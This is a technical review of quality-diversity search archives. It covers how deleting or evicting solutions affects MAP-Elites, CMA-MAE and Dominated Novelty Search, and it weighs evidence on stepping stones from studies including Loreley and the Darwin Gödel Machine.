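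Deletion can improve an archive when the recorded quality is wrong. If evaluation is noisy, a mediocre solution with one lucky trial may keep its cell even when better ones are found. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) deals with this by keeping several solutions in each cell. Its algorithm picks a cell at random and then a parent from that cell, with better solutions more likely to be chosen. Deleting one solution from such an archive leaves the others in its cell available as parents, so a developer would have to delete them all to empty the cell.

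Deleting a solution lowers the quality a newcomer needs to enter the cell only if the developer also erases the stored quality. MAP-Elites pseudocode usually stores solutions and their qualities in separate tables, so a developer could remove a solution but leave its quality of 0.9. The cell would then have no solution to use as a parent, but the algorithm would still reject a newcomer with a quality of 0.2 and accept one with 0.95.

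The usual measures of an archive don't always show what a deletion has done. Deleting the elite with quality 0.9 reduces coverage by one cell and the QD-score, the summed quality of all archived solutions, by 0.9. The newcomer with quality 0.2 restores the lost coverage but adds only 0.2 to the QD-score. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* makes a similar distinction between the time a search needs to fill every cell and the time it needs to put the best possible solution in every cell, which is at least as long. Neither coverage nor QD-score shows whether the newcomer behaves in the way the developer objected to, because two solutions in the same cell can differ in ways the axes don't measure.

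### How many elites share the reproduction

When N cells are filled, each elite has a 1/N chance of being the next parent. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) uses this in a proof about the set cover problem, which asks for the lowest-weight collection of sets that together contain m given elements. The archive sorts partial solutions by how many elements they cover, from 0 to m, so there are m + 1 cells and every elite has at least a 1/(m + 1) chance of being chosen. This minimum puts an upper bound on the average wait for the next step towards a good cover. Even an unimpressive intermediate solution has this chance of being chosen, but only while it remains in the archive.

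A finer grid lowers each elite's minimum chance of being chosen as a parent. Vassiliades and colleagues draw 100 parents per generation in their example. At that rate, an elite in an archive of 1,000 would be chosen about once every 10 generations, and one in an archive of a million about once every 10,000. With a single cell, the algorithm keeps only the best solution found so far and mutates it repeatedly, which is ordinary hill climbing.

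To control the number of cells, they replaced the grid with a centroidal Voronoi tessellation. This method spreads a chosen number of points evenly through behaviour space and assigns each solution to the cell of the nearest point. They compared it with the ordinary grid on a simulated six-legged robot, using 10,000 cells throughout. The figures are median speeds of the best gait over 20 runs:

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the ordinary grid | Ordinary grid | 10,000 Voronoi cells |
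|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 24 | nearly 17 million | 0.16 m/s | 0.44 m/s |

Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the slower gaits to weaker selection for quality. Another experiment suggests that gaits get slower only beyond a certain number of cells. With a six-number descriptor, changing the number of Voronoi cells between 10 and 10,000 had no significant effect on the best gait, but 100,000 cells made it worse. But when Vassiliades and colleagues removed one of the robot's legs and searched the archive for a gait that still worked, archives of 10 cells gave the worst results and archives of 10,000 the best.

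Only elites in filled cells can be parents, so a grid with many more cells may not have many more parents. In the maze, the ordinary grid was 72% full with the end-point descriptor (about 3,600 elites) and 0.5% full with the 20-number descriptor (a little over 5,000). The second grid had about 200 times as many cells but less than 50% more possible parents, which may be why performance in the maze hardly changed.

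A finer grid makes any single deletion weaker. Suppose an unwanted behaviour fills 4% of a completely full map. On a 10 × 10 grid it occupies four cells, so deleting one elite removes 25% of the parents with that behaviour. On a 100 × 100 grid it occupies 400 cells, so deleting one elite removes only 0.25% of them and leaves close relatives in the surrounding cells. Deleting the whole region removes 4% of all parents on either grid. A lineage's share of reproduction is the share of filled cells it holds, so it must occupy many more cells on the finer grid to keep the same share.

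These odds apply when the algorithm chooses parents uniformly, but developers often change that. Mouret and Clune tried favouring some cells by their position, such as cells with empty neighbours, and in preliminary tests found no benefit over uniform choice. *Monte Carlo Elites* (2021) found that favouring new elites, or elites that had rarely been parents, beat uniform choice on every measure in three test problems. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns an elite's position on the map and the second its history. Both kinds of bias would concentrate the search around a deleted region, since favouring cells with empty neighbours means choosing parents around the hole more often, and favouring new elites means doing the same for whatever fills it.

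*Monte Carlo Elites* also compares keeping a separate history for each elite with keeping one for each cell, though neither rule was designed with deletion in mind. If each elite has its own history, a new solution in an emptied cell starts with no record and is selected as often as any other new elite, whereas a cell's history can outlast the deletion, so the new solution may be selected less often.

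Adding elites also dilutes biased selection. In an example from Colas and colleagues, two elites with novelty scores of 2 and 1 are chosen in proportion to their scores, so the first has a 2/3 chance of being picked. Adding a third elite with a score of 1 lowers that chance to 1/2. Each choice matters a great deal in their algorithm, which runs ten generations of about 10,000 trials each to improve one chosen elite. They therefore restrict exploratory steps to the five most novel cells.

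Their algorithm calculates those novelty scores from a separate record of every controller it has evaluated after an improvement step, including those that never entered the map. Deleting an elite from the map doesn't change this record. A new solution can still enter the empty cell, but it is less likely to be picked for its novelty because similar controllers remain in the record.

### Softer thresholds

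In ordinary MAP-Elites, a cell's bar jumps to the quality of each new elite. CMA-MAE, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing, raises the bar gradually. It gives each cell e a threshold, written tₑ, which starts at a minimum quality that the developer sets. A solution x of quality f(x) enters the cell if f(x) exceeds tₑ, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards f(x):

$$t_e \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t_e + \alpha f(x)$$

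The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the threshold moves. Because the threshold usually stays below the best quality found in the cell, a worse solution can replace a better one. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) therefore warns that an implementation must store the best solutions separately.

The threshold also guides the search. CMA-MAE samples new solutions from a bell-shaped distribution over genomes, ranks them by improvement, which is f(x) − tₑ, and shifts the distribution towards those that rank highest. The effect of α is easiest to see in the earlier example. Suppose the minimum is 0 and a solution of quality 0.9 has just entered an empty cell:

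| α | New threshold | Does a newcomer of 0.2 enter? | Improvement from another solution of 0.9 |
|---:|---:|:---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | yes | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | no | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.9 | no | 0 |

When α is 0, the thresholds never move. Returning to a good cell is rewarded as much as discovering one, so the search ranks solutions by quality alone and becomes CMA-ES, a standard single-objective optimiser. When α is 1, one good solution removes most of the reward available in its cell, and the search has to move elsewhere. If the starting minimum is also low enough, any solution in an empty cell outranks any improvement to a filled one, and the algorithm matches its predecessor, CMA-ME, which always ranks new behaviours first. With values in between, the search can work on a promising area for a while before the rising thresholds move it elsewhere. At α = 0.1, the cell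 would have to admit three solutions of quality 0.9 before its threshold passed 0.2.

CMA-MAE's developers reported that it outperformed the then-leading quality-diversity algorithms on several benchmarks. They also found that the archive's resolution did not affect its performance, which was robust to the choice of α. The benchmarks may have favoured it. Faldor and Flageat say that a version scaled up to large neural-network controllers is competitive on robot tasks, but that PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines random mutation with gradients from reinforcement learning, still does better.

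No value of α excludes a region. A threshold is a weighted average of the starting minimum and the qualities that the cell has admitted, so it never exceeds the best of them. A solution better than everything previously found in its cell will always get in. The learning rate usually applies to the whole archive, so raising it to drive the search out of one area also drives it out of every other well-explored area.

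CMA-MAE lets a developer separate the two effects of a deletion. If the developer removes the stored solution but leaves the threshold, the search ranks new solutions as before. If the developer also resets the threshold to its minimum, the improvement from another solution scoring 0.9 returns to 0.9. At α = 0 the reset changes nothing, because the threshold had never moved. At α = 1 it raises the improvement from zero to one of the largest available. Resetting a cell should therefore attract the search back most strongly when the algorithm is set to explore, and this pull resembles the one that a gap in the archive creates in novelty search. This prediction follows from the update rule, but the published tests of CMA-MAE do not examine it.

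A more recent method removes the option of resetting a single cell. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) addresses problems in which many solutions have similar descriptors, so thresholds stored per cell do little to guide the search. It trains a neural network to estimate the threshold at any point in behaviour space instead of storing thresholds in the archive. Deleting an archived solution would not change the network's estimate until further training altered it, which could also shift the estimates for nearby behaviours that the developer wanted to keep.

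## Archives of fixed size: how the evicted are chosen

In MAP-Elites, a new solution can replace only the elite in its own cell. Many other archives have no grid. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) calls these archives unstructured and describes them as plain sets of solutions that rely on the distances between descriptors to preserve diversity. When such an archive has a fixed capacity and is full, adding a solution means removing another, possibly one far from it in behaviour space.

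### Doing without a grid

The developer must set a grid's limits in advance, which is impractical when a neural network learns the descriptor during the run. In *Dominated Novelty Search*, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) add that some cells may cover behaviour that no solution can produce, such as standing inside a wall. Those cells stay empty, so the archive holds fewer solutions than it has room for.

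An older alternative, called Threshold-Elites, requires a minimum distance l between solutions. A new solution more than l from its nearest neighbour enters the archive. A closer one replaces that neighbour only if it is better in both quality and novelty. Deleting a solution from this archive therefore has much the same effect as emptying a cell.

The threshold controls the archive's size only indirectly and is hard to set. For a maze robot, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried nine values of l between 0.0001 and 3. The best was 0.01 when the descriptor recorded two points on the robot's path and 3 when it recorded 1,000. A fixed capacity avoids this tuning but needs a rule for choosing which solutions to evict.

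### Five solutions and a newcomer

Suppose an archive has room for five solutions and the descriptor is a single number. The table lists the solutions in order of arrival.

| Solution | Position | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | 7 | 0.7 |
| E | 10 | 0.6 |

A sixth solution, F, now arrives at position 30 with a quality of only 0.1.

**Random eviction** gives each of the five the same chance of being removed. Salehi and colleagues used this rule for the bounded novelty archives in their spiral experiments. If each admission evicts one entry at random from an archive of N, about 37% of the original entries remain after N admissions and about 5% after 3N. They also ran a grid version in which a newcomer replaced a cell's occupant with a small fixed probability, regardless of quality.

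**Eviction by age** removes A, the best solution in the archive. Every entry lasts for exactly N admissions, however useful it is. *RDEx-CASK* (2026) uses a circular archive of this kind in differential evolution, which creates new solutions by adding the difference between two existing solutions to a third. The archive stores up to 50 solutions that better ones have replaced, and the algorithm sometimes uses one of them to calculate the difference. Its developers tried capacities from 20 to 300. Smaller archives supplied too little variety, while larger ones kept stale solutions that hurt the later stages of the search.

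That result comes from a search for a single best solution, where early attempts become obsolete. In a quality-diversity archive, an early solution may be the only example of its behaviour. In one version of novelty search, Lehman and Stanley overwrote the oldest entries, but nobody appears to have published a quality-diversity archive that evicts purely by age.

**Eviction by low quality** rejects F. An ordinary genetic algorithm works this way, pooling parents and offspring and keeping the N fittest. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that such global competition often makes the population converge on one dominant solution. In this example, slight variants of A would gradually replace everything else.

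**Eviction by crowding** admits F and removes B or C, which are only 1 apart. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, use a rule of this kind to evolve players for two-sided games such as Pong. They describe each match by a numerical summary of an image of it, which has too many dimensions for an ordinary grid. For each opponent, they keep what they call a growing archive of up to 20 solutions. It works as follows:

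1. While there is room, each new solution founds a cell centred on its own descriptor.
2. Once the archive is full, the algorithm finds the two cell centres that are closest together. If the newcomer is farther from every centre than those two are from each other, it founds a new cell and one of the two old cells disappears.
3. Otherwise the newcomer competes on quality with the elite of the nearest cell.

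Quality has no influence on which cell is removed. The published pseudocode compares how far each of the two centres is from its nearest neighbour, presumably to remove the more crowded one. But the two are each other's nearest neighbours, so the distances are always equal. The pseudocode then removes whichever is stored later, which in the example is C, with a quality of 0.8. If the comparison left out the distance between the two, B would be removed instead, because it is 2 away from D while C is 3 away.

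The growing archive also keeps a backup list of earlier solutions for each cell. Cell boundaries shift whenever a centre is replaced, which can leave an elite outside its own cell. The algorithm then restores an earlier solution from that cell's list. A developer who deleted an elite would have to clear the list too, or a later repair might bring back a solution that the elite had replaced.

Crowding also depends on what the algorithm measures, because solutions with similar scores may be built quite differently. In *Impact of diversity on bounded archives for multi-objective local search*, Coco, Borée and colleagues (2026) studied archives for problems with several goals. One established rule divides the space of possible scores into regions and removes a random solution from the most crowded region. Their own rule instead counts the positions at which two solutions differ. It outperformed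 the established rule in their tests on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the best route through a set of cities.

### Pruning in a fixed order

Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, combine several criteria. Each solution in their archive, which they call a branch, is a robot controller together with what it needs for further training. This includes a mask that switches off some of the controller's neurons, a second network that estimates future reward, and a store of past experience. They sort branches into tiers by sparsity, the share of the controller that the mask removes. When the archive exceeds its capacity, the algorithm prunes it in this order:

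1. It enforces a limit on the share of dense branches, those whose masks remove little.
2. It protects tiers that have too few members.
3. It removes branches of low quality or low diversity.

The order matters because a fast robot with a dense controller can be evicted while a slower one with a sparse controller stays. If the algorithm considered quality first, it could evict the slower robot instead.

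If a developer deleted every branch in a sparse tier, these rules would help the tier refill. When a tier is below its minimum quota, its new members get a bonus that makes them more competitive for admission, and the bonus grows with the shortfall up to a maximum. The algorithm would then protect the admitted branches from pruning. To keep sparse branches out, the developer would have to change the quota and the protection rule. The limit on dense branches would not need to change, because it applies for the whole run.

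### Forgetting what was better

Like a deletion, routine eviction can lower the standard for later solutions. In the example, if the growing archive has removed C, the next solution at position 4 has to beat only B's quality of 0.5 instead of C's 0.8.

Researchers who work on problems with several goals describe a related fault, called deterioration, in which an archive keeps a solution that is worse than one it evicted earlier. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (2023) gives the example of an archive with room for three solutions that first holds a, b and c, and later holds a, e and c, which is a worse set. This can happen when a crowding rule evicts b before e arrives, because b would have ruled e out.

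The order of arrival can matter even when no solution is better than another. Li (2021), in *Is Our Archiving Reliable?*, fed artificial sequences of solutions to six archiving methods, five of them well established. Two of the sequences each had 5,151 points arranged in the same shape, and no point beat another on every goal. In one sequence the points arrived from the outside inwards, and in the other from the inside outwards. Each archive had room for 105 points. Li concluded that the order matters and that current algorithms may fail to keep a representative set even after finding every optimal solution.

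Li tested archives without a search producing the solutions. In a real run, the archive may also supply the parents of new solutions, in which case an early eviction affects which solutions are generated later as well as which are kept.

### Dominated Novelty Search

*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warned that competition between solutions causes an unintended loss of diversity in several methods that mix novelty and quality. Dominated Novelty Search, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores each solution by its distance from solutions better than it.

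Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, use a version that counts the three nearest solutions of equal or higher quality. The score of solution i is:

$$\tilde f_i = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|d_i-d_j\|$$

Here dᵢ is the descriptor of solution i, and Nᵢ is the set of those three neighbours. If fewer than three solutions qualify, the algorithm averages over those that do. If none qualifies, the score is infinite. In each generation the algorithm pools the archive with the new offspring, scores and ranks them all, and keeps as many of the highest-ranked as the archive can hold.

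Applied to the five solutions and F, the formula gives these scores:

| Solution | Quality | Distances that count | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 0.9 | none | infinite |
| F | 0.1 | 20, 23, 25 | 22.67 |
| E | 0.6 | 3, 6, 10 | 6.33 |
| D | 0.7 | 3, 7 | 5 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1, 2, 5 | 2.67 |

F enters and B leaves, although they are 25 apart and B is five times as good. B leaves because it ranks last in the pool of six. F did not lower B's score, since only equal or better solutions affect a solution's score.

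Now suppose another poor solution arrives at position −30, with a quality of 0.05. It scores 33.67. The algorithm evicts C, which has the lowest score in the pool (4) but the second-highest quality in the archive. *The MAP-Elites Grid is Dead. Long Live Dominated Novelty Search!* (2025), a summary by the algorithm's developers, explains that a solution is eliminated only if a better one is close by. But "close" is relative, since a full archive can evict a solution because others are even farther from anything better. Unlike a walled maze, an unbounded space sets no limit on how remote a poor solution can be.

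The original version counts only strictly better solutions, so it handles ties differently from Calamita and colleagues' formula. If the best solution has an exact copy, both score infinity in the original version and stay. Under Calamita and colleagues' formula, each copy's only qualifying neighbour is the other, at distance 0, so both fall to the bottom of the ranking. Exact copies should be rare when mutation adds continuous random noise.

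Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested Dominated Novelty Search on three simulated walking tasks and a maze, with ten runs per setting. To compare archives of different shapes, they measured coverage and QD-score after sorting each archive's solutions into a separate random grid. Dominated Novelty Search beat Threshold-Elites on all three walking tasks. It beat MAP-Elites on the two where some behaviours were impossible, and did about as well on the third, where the grid fitted the space of possible behaviours. It also beat MAP-Elites in the maze at every descriptor length they tried. Changing the number of neighbours made no significant difference in the maze setting where they tested it.

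The advantage may not hold for every use. Anne and colleagues tried Dominated Novelty Search, counting five neighbours, in place of their growing archive. In Pong, the growing archive produced significantly stronger players. Its best left-hand player typically won 59.7% of its matches, compared with 55.4% under Dominated Novelty Search. In a game where two pursuers chase two evaders, Dominated Novelty Search produced a wider range of pursuers. They conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants quality or diversity.

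Deletion has two effects under Dominated Novelty Search. Suppose the developer deletes C and D from the original five solutions. This opens two places that offspring from anywhere in behaviour space can fill, unlike an emptied cell in MAP-Elites. It also raises B's score from 2.67 to 5, because the nearest solutions better than B are now A and E. Poorer solutions near the deleted ones therefore become harder to evict.

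The size of the second effect depends on the quality of the solution the developer deletes. Removing F would leave every other score unchanged, because F is worse than all the others. Removing A would make C the best solution and raise its score from 4 to infinity, so the algorithm could not evict C until a solution at least as good appeared.

### Getting in and staying in

The algorithm re-ranks the whole pool every generation, so a solution that enters the archive may soon leave it. Calamita and colleagues investigated whether the same properties predict both entry and long-term survival. Their preprint covers one algorithm and one way of producing offspring.

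The experiments used three standard tasks: positioning a jointed arm, controlling a four-legged robot that could move in any direction, and controlling a two-legged walker. The archive held 256, 1,024 or 4,096 solutions, and each generation produced 256 offspring. Larger archives therefore had lower turnover, the rate at which new solutions replace members. Each setting had five or ten runs of 10,000 generations.

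About 13% of offspring entered the archive on the arm task, 10% on the four-legged robot and 4% on the walker. At a rate of 10%, an archive of 1,024 would take in about 26 solutions per generation, and every 40 generations it would take in as many as it can hold. To count as persistent in the main analysis, an offspring had to be in the archive 1,000 generations after its creation.

With these settings, the algorithm would fill a gap in the archive immediately. It pools 1,280 solutions and discards 256 to meet the archive's capacity of 1,024. If a developer deleted 100 members just before the ranking, the algorithm would discard only 156. The archive would still end up full, and 100 solutions that would otherwise have been discarded would keep or gain a place.

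Calamita and colleagues tested twelve possible predictors. The clearest was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps between a parent and the founder of its line. With an archive capacity of 1,024, offspring of parents with shallow lineages entered the archive more easily on all three tasks, while those of parents with deep lineages were more likely to persist.

They measured this with AUC, which for persistence is the chance that a parent whose offspring persisted has a deeper lineage than one whose offspring did not, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means depth predicts nothing. On the four-legged robot, the AUC rose from about 0.60 in the smallest archive to 0.70 in the largest, so even the stronger association leaves much unexplained. Changing the capacity also changes how solutions compete and how much of behaviour space the archive can cover, so Calamita and colleagues do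 not claim that lower turnover caused the rise.

Time might explain part of the pattern. Early in a run, lineages are shallow and a new solution faces weak competition, but better solutions may soon displace it. Later, lineages are deeper and entry is harder, but solutions that get in may last longer because the archive may change more slowly. Depth could then predict survival without contributing to it. Calamita and colleagues calculated one AUC per predictor for each run, and they do not report comparing only solutions born at about the same time.

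They also tested whether the predictors could improve the search, using only the four-legged robot. They favoured parents that ranked higher on a chosen property. At the moderate setting, the top-ranked parent was about 7 times as likely to be chosen as the bottom-ranked one. At the strong setting, it was about 22,000 times as likely, and roughly 63% of the chosen parents came from the top tenth of the archive.

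Favouring deep lineages made no clear difference. At a capacity of 1,024, the QD-score was 3.130 million with the moderate preference for depth, 3.125 million with that preference reversed and 3.156 million with uniform choice. These differences were within the variation between runs.

Parent quality predicted persistence about five times as strongly at a capacity of 4,096 as at 256, so if weak prediction had been the obstacle, favouring good parents should have helped in the largest archive. Moderate bias towards good parents did no better than uniform choice. Strong bias cut the QD-score by 43.6% at a capacity of 1,024 and by 64.4% at 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage fell from almost 100% to 51.7%, while the best quality hardly changed. These losses show that concentrating reproduction on very few parents can do harm, but the strong setting is so extreme that the losses are little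 guide to the effect of milder preferences.

Finally, Calamita and colleagues changed the survival rule by combining each solution's score with its distance from a limited record of solutions the search had already evaluated. The table gives the final QD-score as a percentage of the unmodified algorithm's, for archives of 1,024 solutions.

| Task | Quarter weight | Half weight | Full weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
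| Arm | 98.9 | 96.0 | 66.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 97.0 | 94.2 | 78.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 95.8 | 94.6 | 60.9 |

On both walking tasks, the loss in QD-score closely followed the loss of coverage and had little to do with the best quality found. The arm task adds no independent evidence, because its QD-score was almost identical to coverage by construction. Across all the rules tested, those that changed the ranking more tended to lose more. Calamita and colleagues infer that the original ranking is hard to improve by small changes, although other kinds of change might do better.

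The modified rules applied in every generation, whereas the ordinary ranking resumes immediately after a single deletion. A developer who deleted the same kind of solution in every generation would in effect be running a different survival rule, and might lose coverage as a result. The table suggests that this loss could stay small as long as the original ranking still decides most evictions.

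## Which stepping stones lead somewhere, and whether that can be known in advance

Deleting a solution also removes every descendant it would have had. If weak solutions rarely become ancestors of good ones, deleting them does little harm. If they often do, the harm depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which ones will. Ancestry records help show how often weak solutions lead to good ones, but they show only which solutions a search used, and the search might have done just as well without them.

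### Where good solutions come from

Mouret and Clune traced ancestry in a MAP-Elites archive of small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The map's axes were connection cost and modularity (how far a network splits into separate groups of connections). In a random sample of elites, most had a parent from the same region of the map, and none had a parent more than halfway across it. But many of the best elites came from a parent a medium distance away.

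They then traced the lineages of four randomly chosen elites back to the start of the run. The lineages passed through widely separated parts of the map, and all four began with the same random network. If a developer had emptied one of those regions while a lineage was passing through it, the search would have lost an ancestor of an elite somewhere else. But once an offspring holds its own cell, deleting its parent no longer affects it.

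Four lineages are a small sample, and Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary. A lineage may also pass through a region without depending on it, since the search might have found another route. Mouret and Clune cite a more direct test by Nguyen and colleagues (2015), who compared MAP-Elites with a separate search for each cell. MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell, so solutions from elsewhere on the map do help, but the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

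In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots made of up to 20 modules. Promising new bodies are likely to move badly at first, because adding a module can ruin a controller that suited the old body. They compared three algorithms, with 30 runs of 100,000 evaluations each. One selected only for distance travelled, one treated distance and bodily difference as separate goals, and the third was MAP-Elites, with the numbers of fixed and moving modules as its axes.

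MAP-Elites produced the best robots. To find out why, Nordmoen and colleagues took each robot in the final population, placed all its ancestors on the map, and calculated the coverage and QD-score of that family tree alone. The family trees from MAP-Elites covered more of the map than those from the other two algorithms, even though robots from the distance-only algorithm had far more ancestors. A linear model using these two measures accounted for about 91% of the variation in the best distance.

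That figure is less impressive than it looks. Nordmoen and colleagues fitted the model to the runs it describes and did not use it to predict new ones. Ancestry and performance both build up during a run, so they would tend to rise together even if neither caused the other. MAP-Elites also reserves a place for each body type, which makes varied ancestors likely whether or not they are useful. The model describes whole populations, so a developer can't use it to choose which robot to keep.

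An earlier study by the same group found no measurable performance advantage for MAP-Elites. In the new study, the group chose parents by Cully and Demiris's curiosity score, which rewards parents whose offspring enter the archive, and they credit the score with the improvement. Keeping varied bodies apparently did not improve performance without a good way of choosing parents among them.

Nordmoen and colleagues' best evidence comes from moving the final populations to two harder environments, one with a wall and one with rings of obstacles, and continuing each search for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites did best when each algorithm started from its own population. When all three started from the MAP-Elites population, their results did not differ significantly. This population was therefore valuable even to algorithms that would not have built it. But it differed from the other populations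 in quality as well as variety, and they did not remove parts of it to see which robots mattered.

### A search can use its archive without benefiting from it

*Loreley* (Chen, 2026) separates two claims that ancestry studies tend to treat as one: that a search keeps low-ranked solutions and later breeds from them, and that doing so improves the result.

Loreley is a system in which language models edit a whole code repository, and each edited version is a solution. In the main experiment, the models tried to make Zstandard, a data-compression library, compress faster. Chen compared three policies for choosing what to edit next:

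- **Archive:** pick a filled cell at random from a MAP-Elites grid, edit a version stored there, and show the model two other archived versions as inspiration.
- **Sequential:** edit the best version so far and discard the rest.
- **Independent:** start from the original code every time.

Each policy had 48 attempts in each of seven matched blocks, for a total of 1,008 attempts across all policies. Chen chose the winner of each run on one set of data and measured its speed on another set that the models could not see.

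| Policy | Mean gain in compression speed | Range over seven blocks | Winners that gained at least 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequential | 0.960% | 0.514% to 1.789% | 7 of 7 |
| Archive | 0.824% | 0.062% to 1.390% | 6 of 7 |
| Independent | 0.502% | 0.195% to 1.331% | 2 of 7 |

The archive finished 0.135% below sequential editing, with a 95% interval from 0.556% below to 0.161% above. It finished 0.320% above independent editing, but that interval also included zero. Neither comparison establishes that the archive helps or that the policies are equally good. An advantage of 0.161% would be about a sixth of the average gain from sequential editing, so any advantage the archive had over sequential editing at this budget was probably small.

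Yet the search did breed from versions that sequential editing would have thrown away. In four of the seven blocks, the winner's direct ancestors included at least one version that was not the best when it appeared. The count rises to six if it includes versions shown to the model as inspiration, though the model may not have used them. The four direct lineages contained 15 such ancestors, which appeared between 3 and 42 attempts before the final descendants. For 7 of the 15, the final descendant beat the best score at the time the ancestor appeared.

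These ancestors were stepping stones in the sense that a winner descended from them. But sequential editing reached results at least as good without keeping any such versions, so the ancestry count doesn't measure how much worse the search would have done if it had discarded them.

Some of these ancestors may not have been worse than the version ranked above them. Chen ranked versions by the lower end of the confidence interval for their measured speed. In an earlier Zstandard run, the lower ends for the ten best candidates spanned only 0.276 percentage points, while an estimate was typically 0.541 points above its own lower end. The candidate that later came first on validation data had ranked tenth. If the matched experiment was similarly noisy, a rule that kept only the top-ranked version could have dropped an equally good one.

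The short runs may explain why the archive didn't win. Stepping stones should help late, after several further edits, and Chen notes that 48 attempts may not have been enough. The intermediate results don't support this explanation, though they don't rule it out. The archive had the highest median after 8 and 16 attempts, but sequential editing had overtaken it by attempt 40.

The grid may also have separated versions by the wrong differences. Loreley describes each version by averaging numerical representations of all its files, so an edit to a few files barely changes the average. The system also recalculates the grid's axes as it runs. In the earlier Zstandard run, 22 of the 51 versions that entered the archive would have landed in a different cell under the final axes. An archive organised this way can hold many versions without separating those that lead to different later solutions.

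An edit that slows the code can still lead to a much faster version. In a separate run on the Python library pathspec, a human-written starting edit made the code 0.22% slower, but its descendant four generations later was 25.36% faster on the training workload. Twenty other attempts finished before the search chose the last parent in that line again. A rule that deleted every version slower than the original would have removed the starting edit. But Chen picked this descendant only after the planned winner had failed a memory test, and there was no run without an archive for comparison.

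Chen also cites *FML-bench*, a comparison of search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks. On those tasks, a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree-search agent, and diversity alone was not associated with final performance.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. The agent modifies its own program to produce a new agent, which takes a coding test. The archive keeps every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, however low its score. On one of the two tests, about half of the agents met this standard.

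Low-scoring agents remain available as parents, though the system favours good ones. For an agent that solves a share α of the test tasks and already has n working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no working offspring gets a weight of 0.047. One that solves 50% gets 0.5 if it has no working offspring, but only 0.05 if it has nine. The search therefore returns to weak agents once the strong ones have produced many working offspring.

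Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations and compared it with two simpler versions. They tested with SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | any archived agent, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
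| No archive | the latest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%, so the version without an archive barely improved. But that version keeps only the latest agent, even if an earlier one was better, so one bad modification permanently replaces a good agent. Much of its failure may come from losing good agents and have little to do with weak stepping stones.

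The greedy version is a better test of stepping stones, because it keeps its best agent but never breeds from the others. It closes more than half of the gap on both tests. Breeding from lower-ranked agents might explain the rest, which is 10.3 percentage points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

On Polyglot, that remainder is four tasks, because each agent attempted only 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues give no spread for the greedy version, and one unlucky run could explain much of the difference. The winning agents' scores are probably somewhat inflated too, since picking the top scorer favours luck. The full system's winner scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full Polyglot test, while the starting agent scored about the same on both.

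Two ancestors of the SWE-bench winner, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents but had better descendants. The greedy version would not have bred from either. As in Loreley, this shows that the search used weaker agents, but not that it needed them.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, repeats the comparison on other tasks. Its agents can also rewrite the part of the program that decides how to modify them. The tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Each version ran five times for 100 iterations, and the figures are medians on tasks held back for testing.

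| Version | Paper review (95% interval) | Robot rewards (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| With archive | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Without archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |

Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. With five pairs of runs, the test can reach that level only if it is one-sided and the run with the archive does better in every pair. The upper limit of 0.560 suggests that at least one run without an archive did fairly well at paper review.

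The repeated runs make the result more secure, but they do not isolate the effect of stepping stones. Every new agent, good or bad, again replaced its predecessor, and the comparison did not include a greedy version. The two papers also share two authors, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, so the second is not an independent replication.

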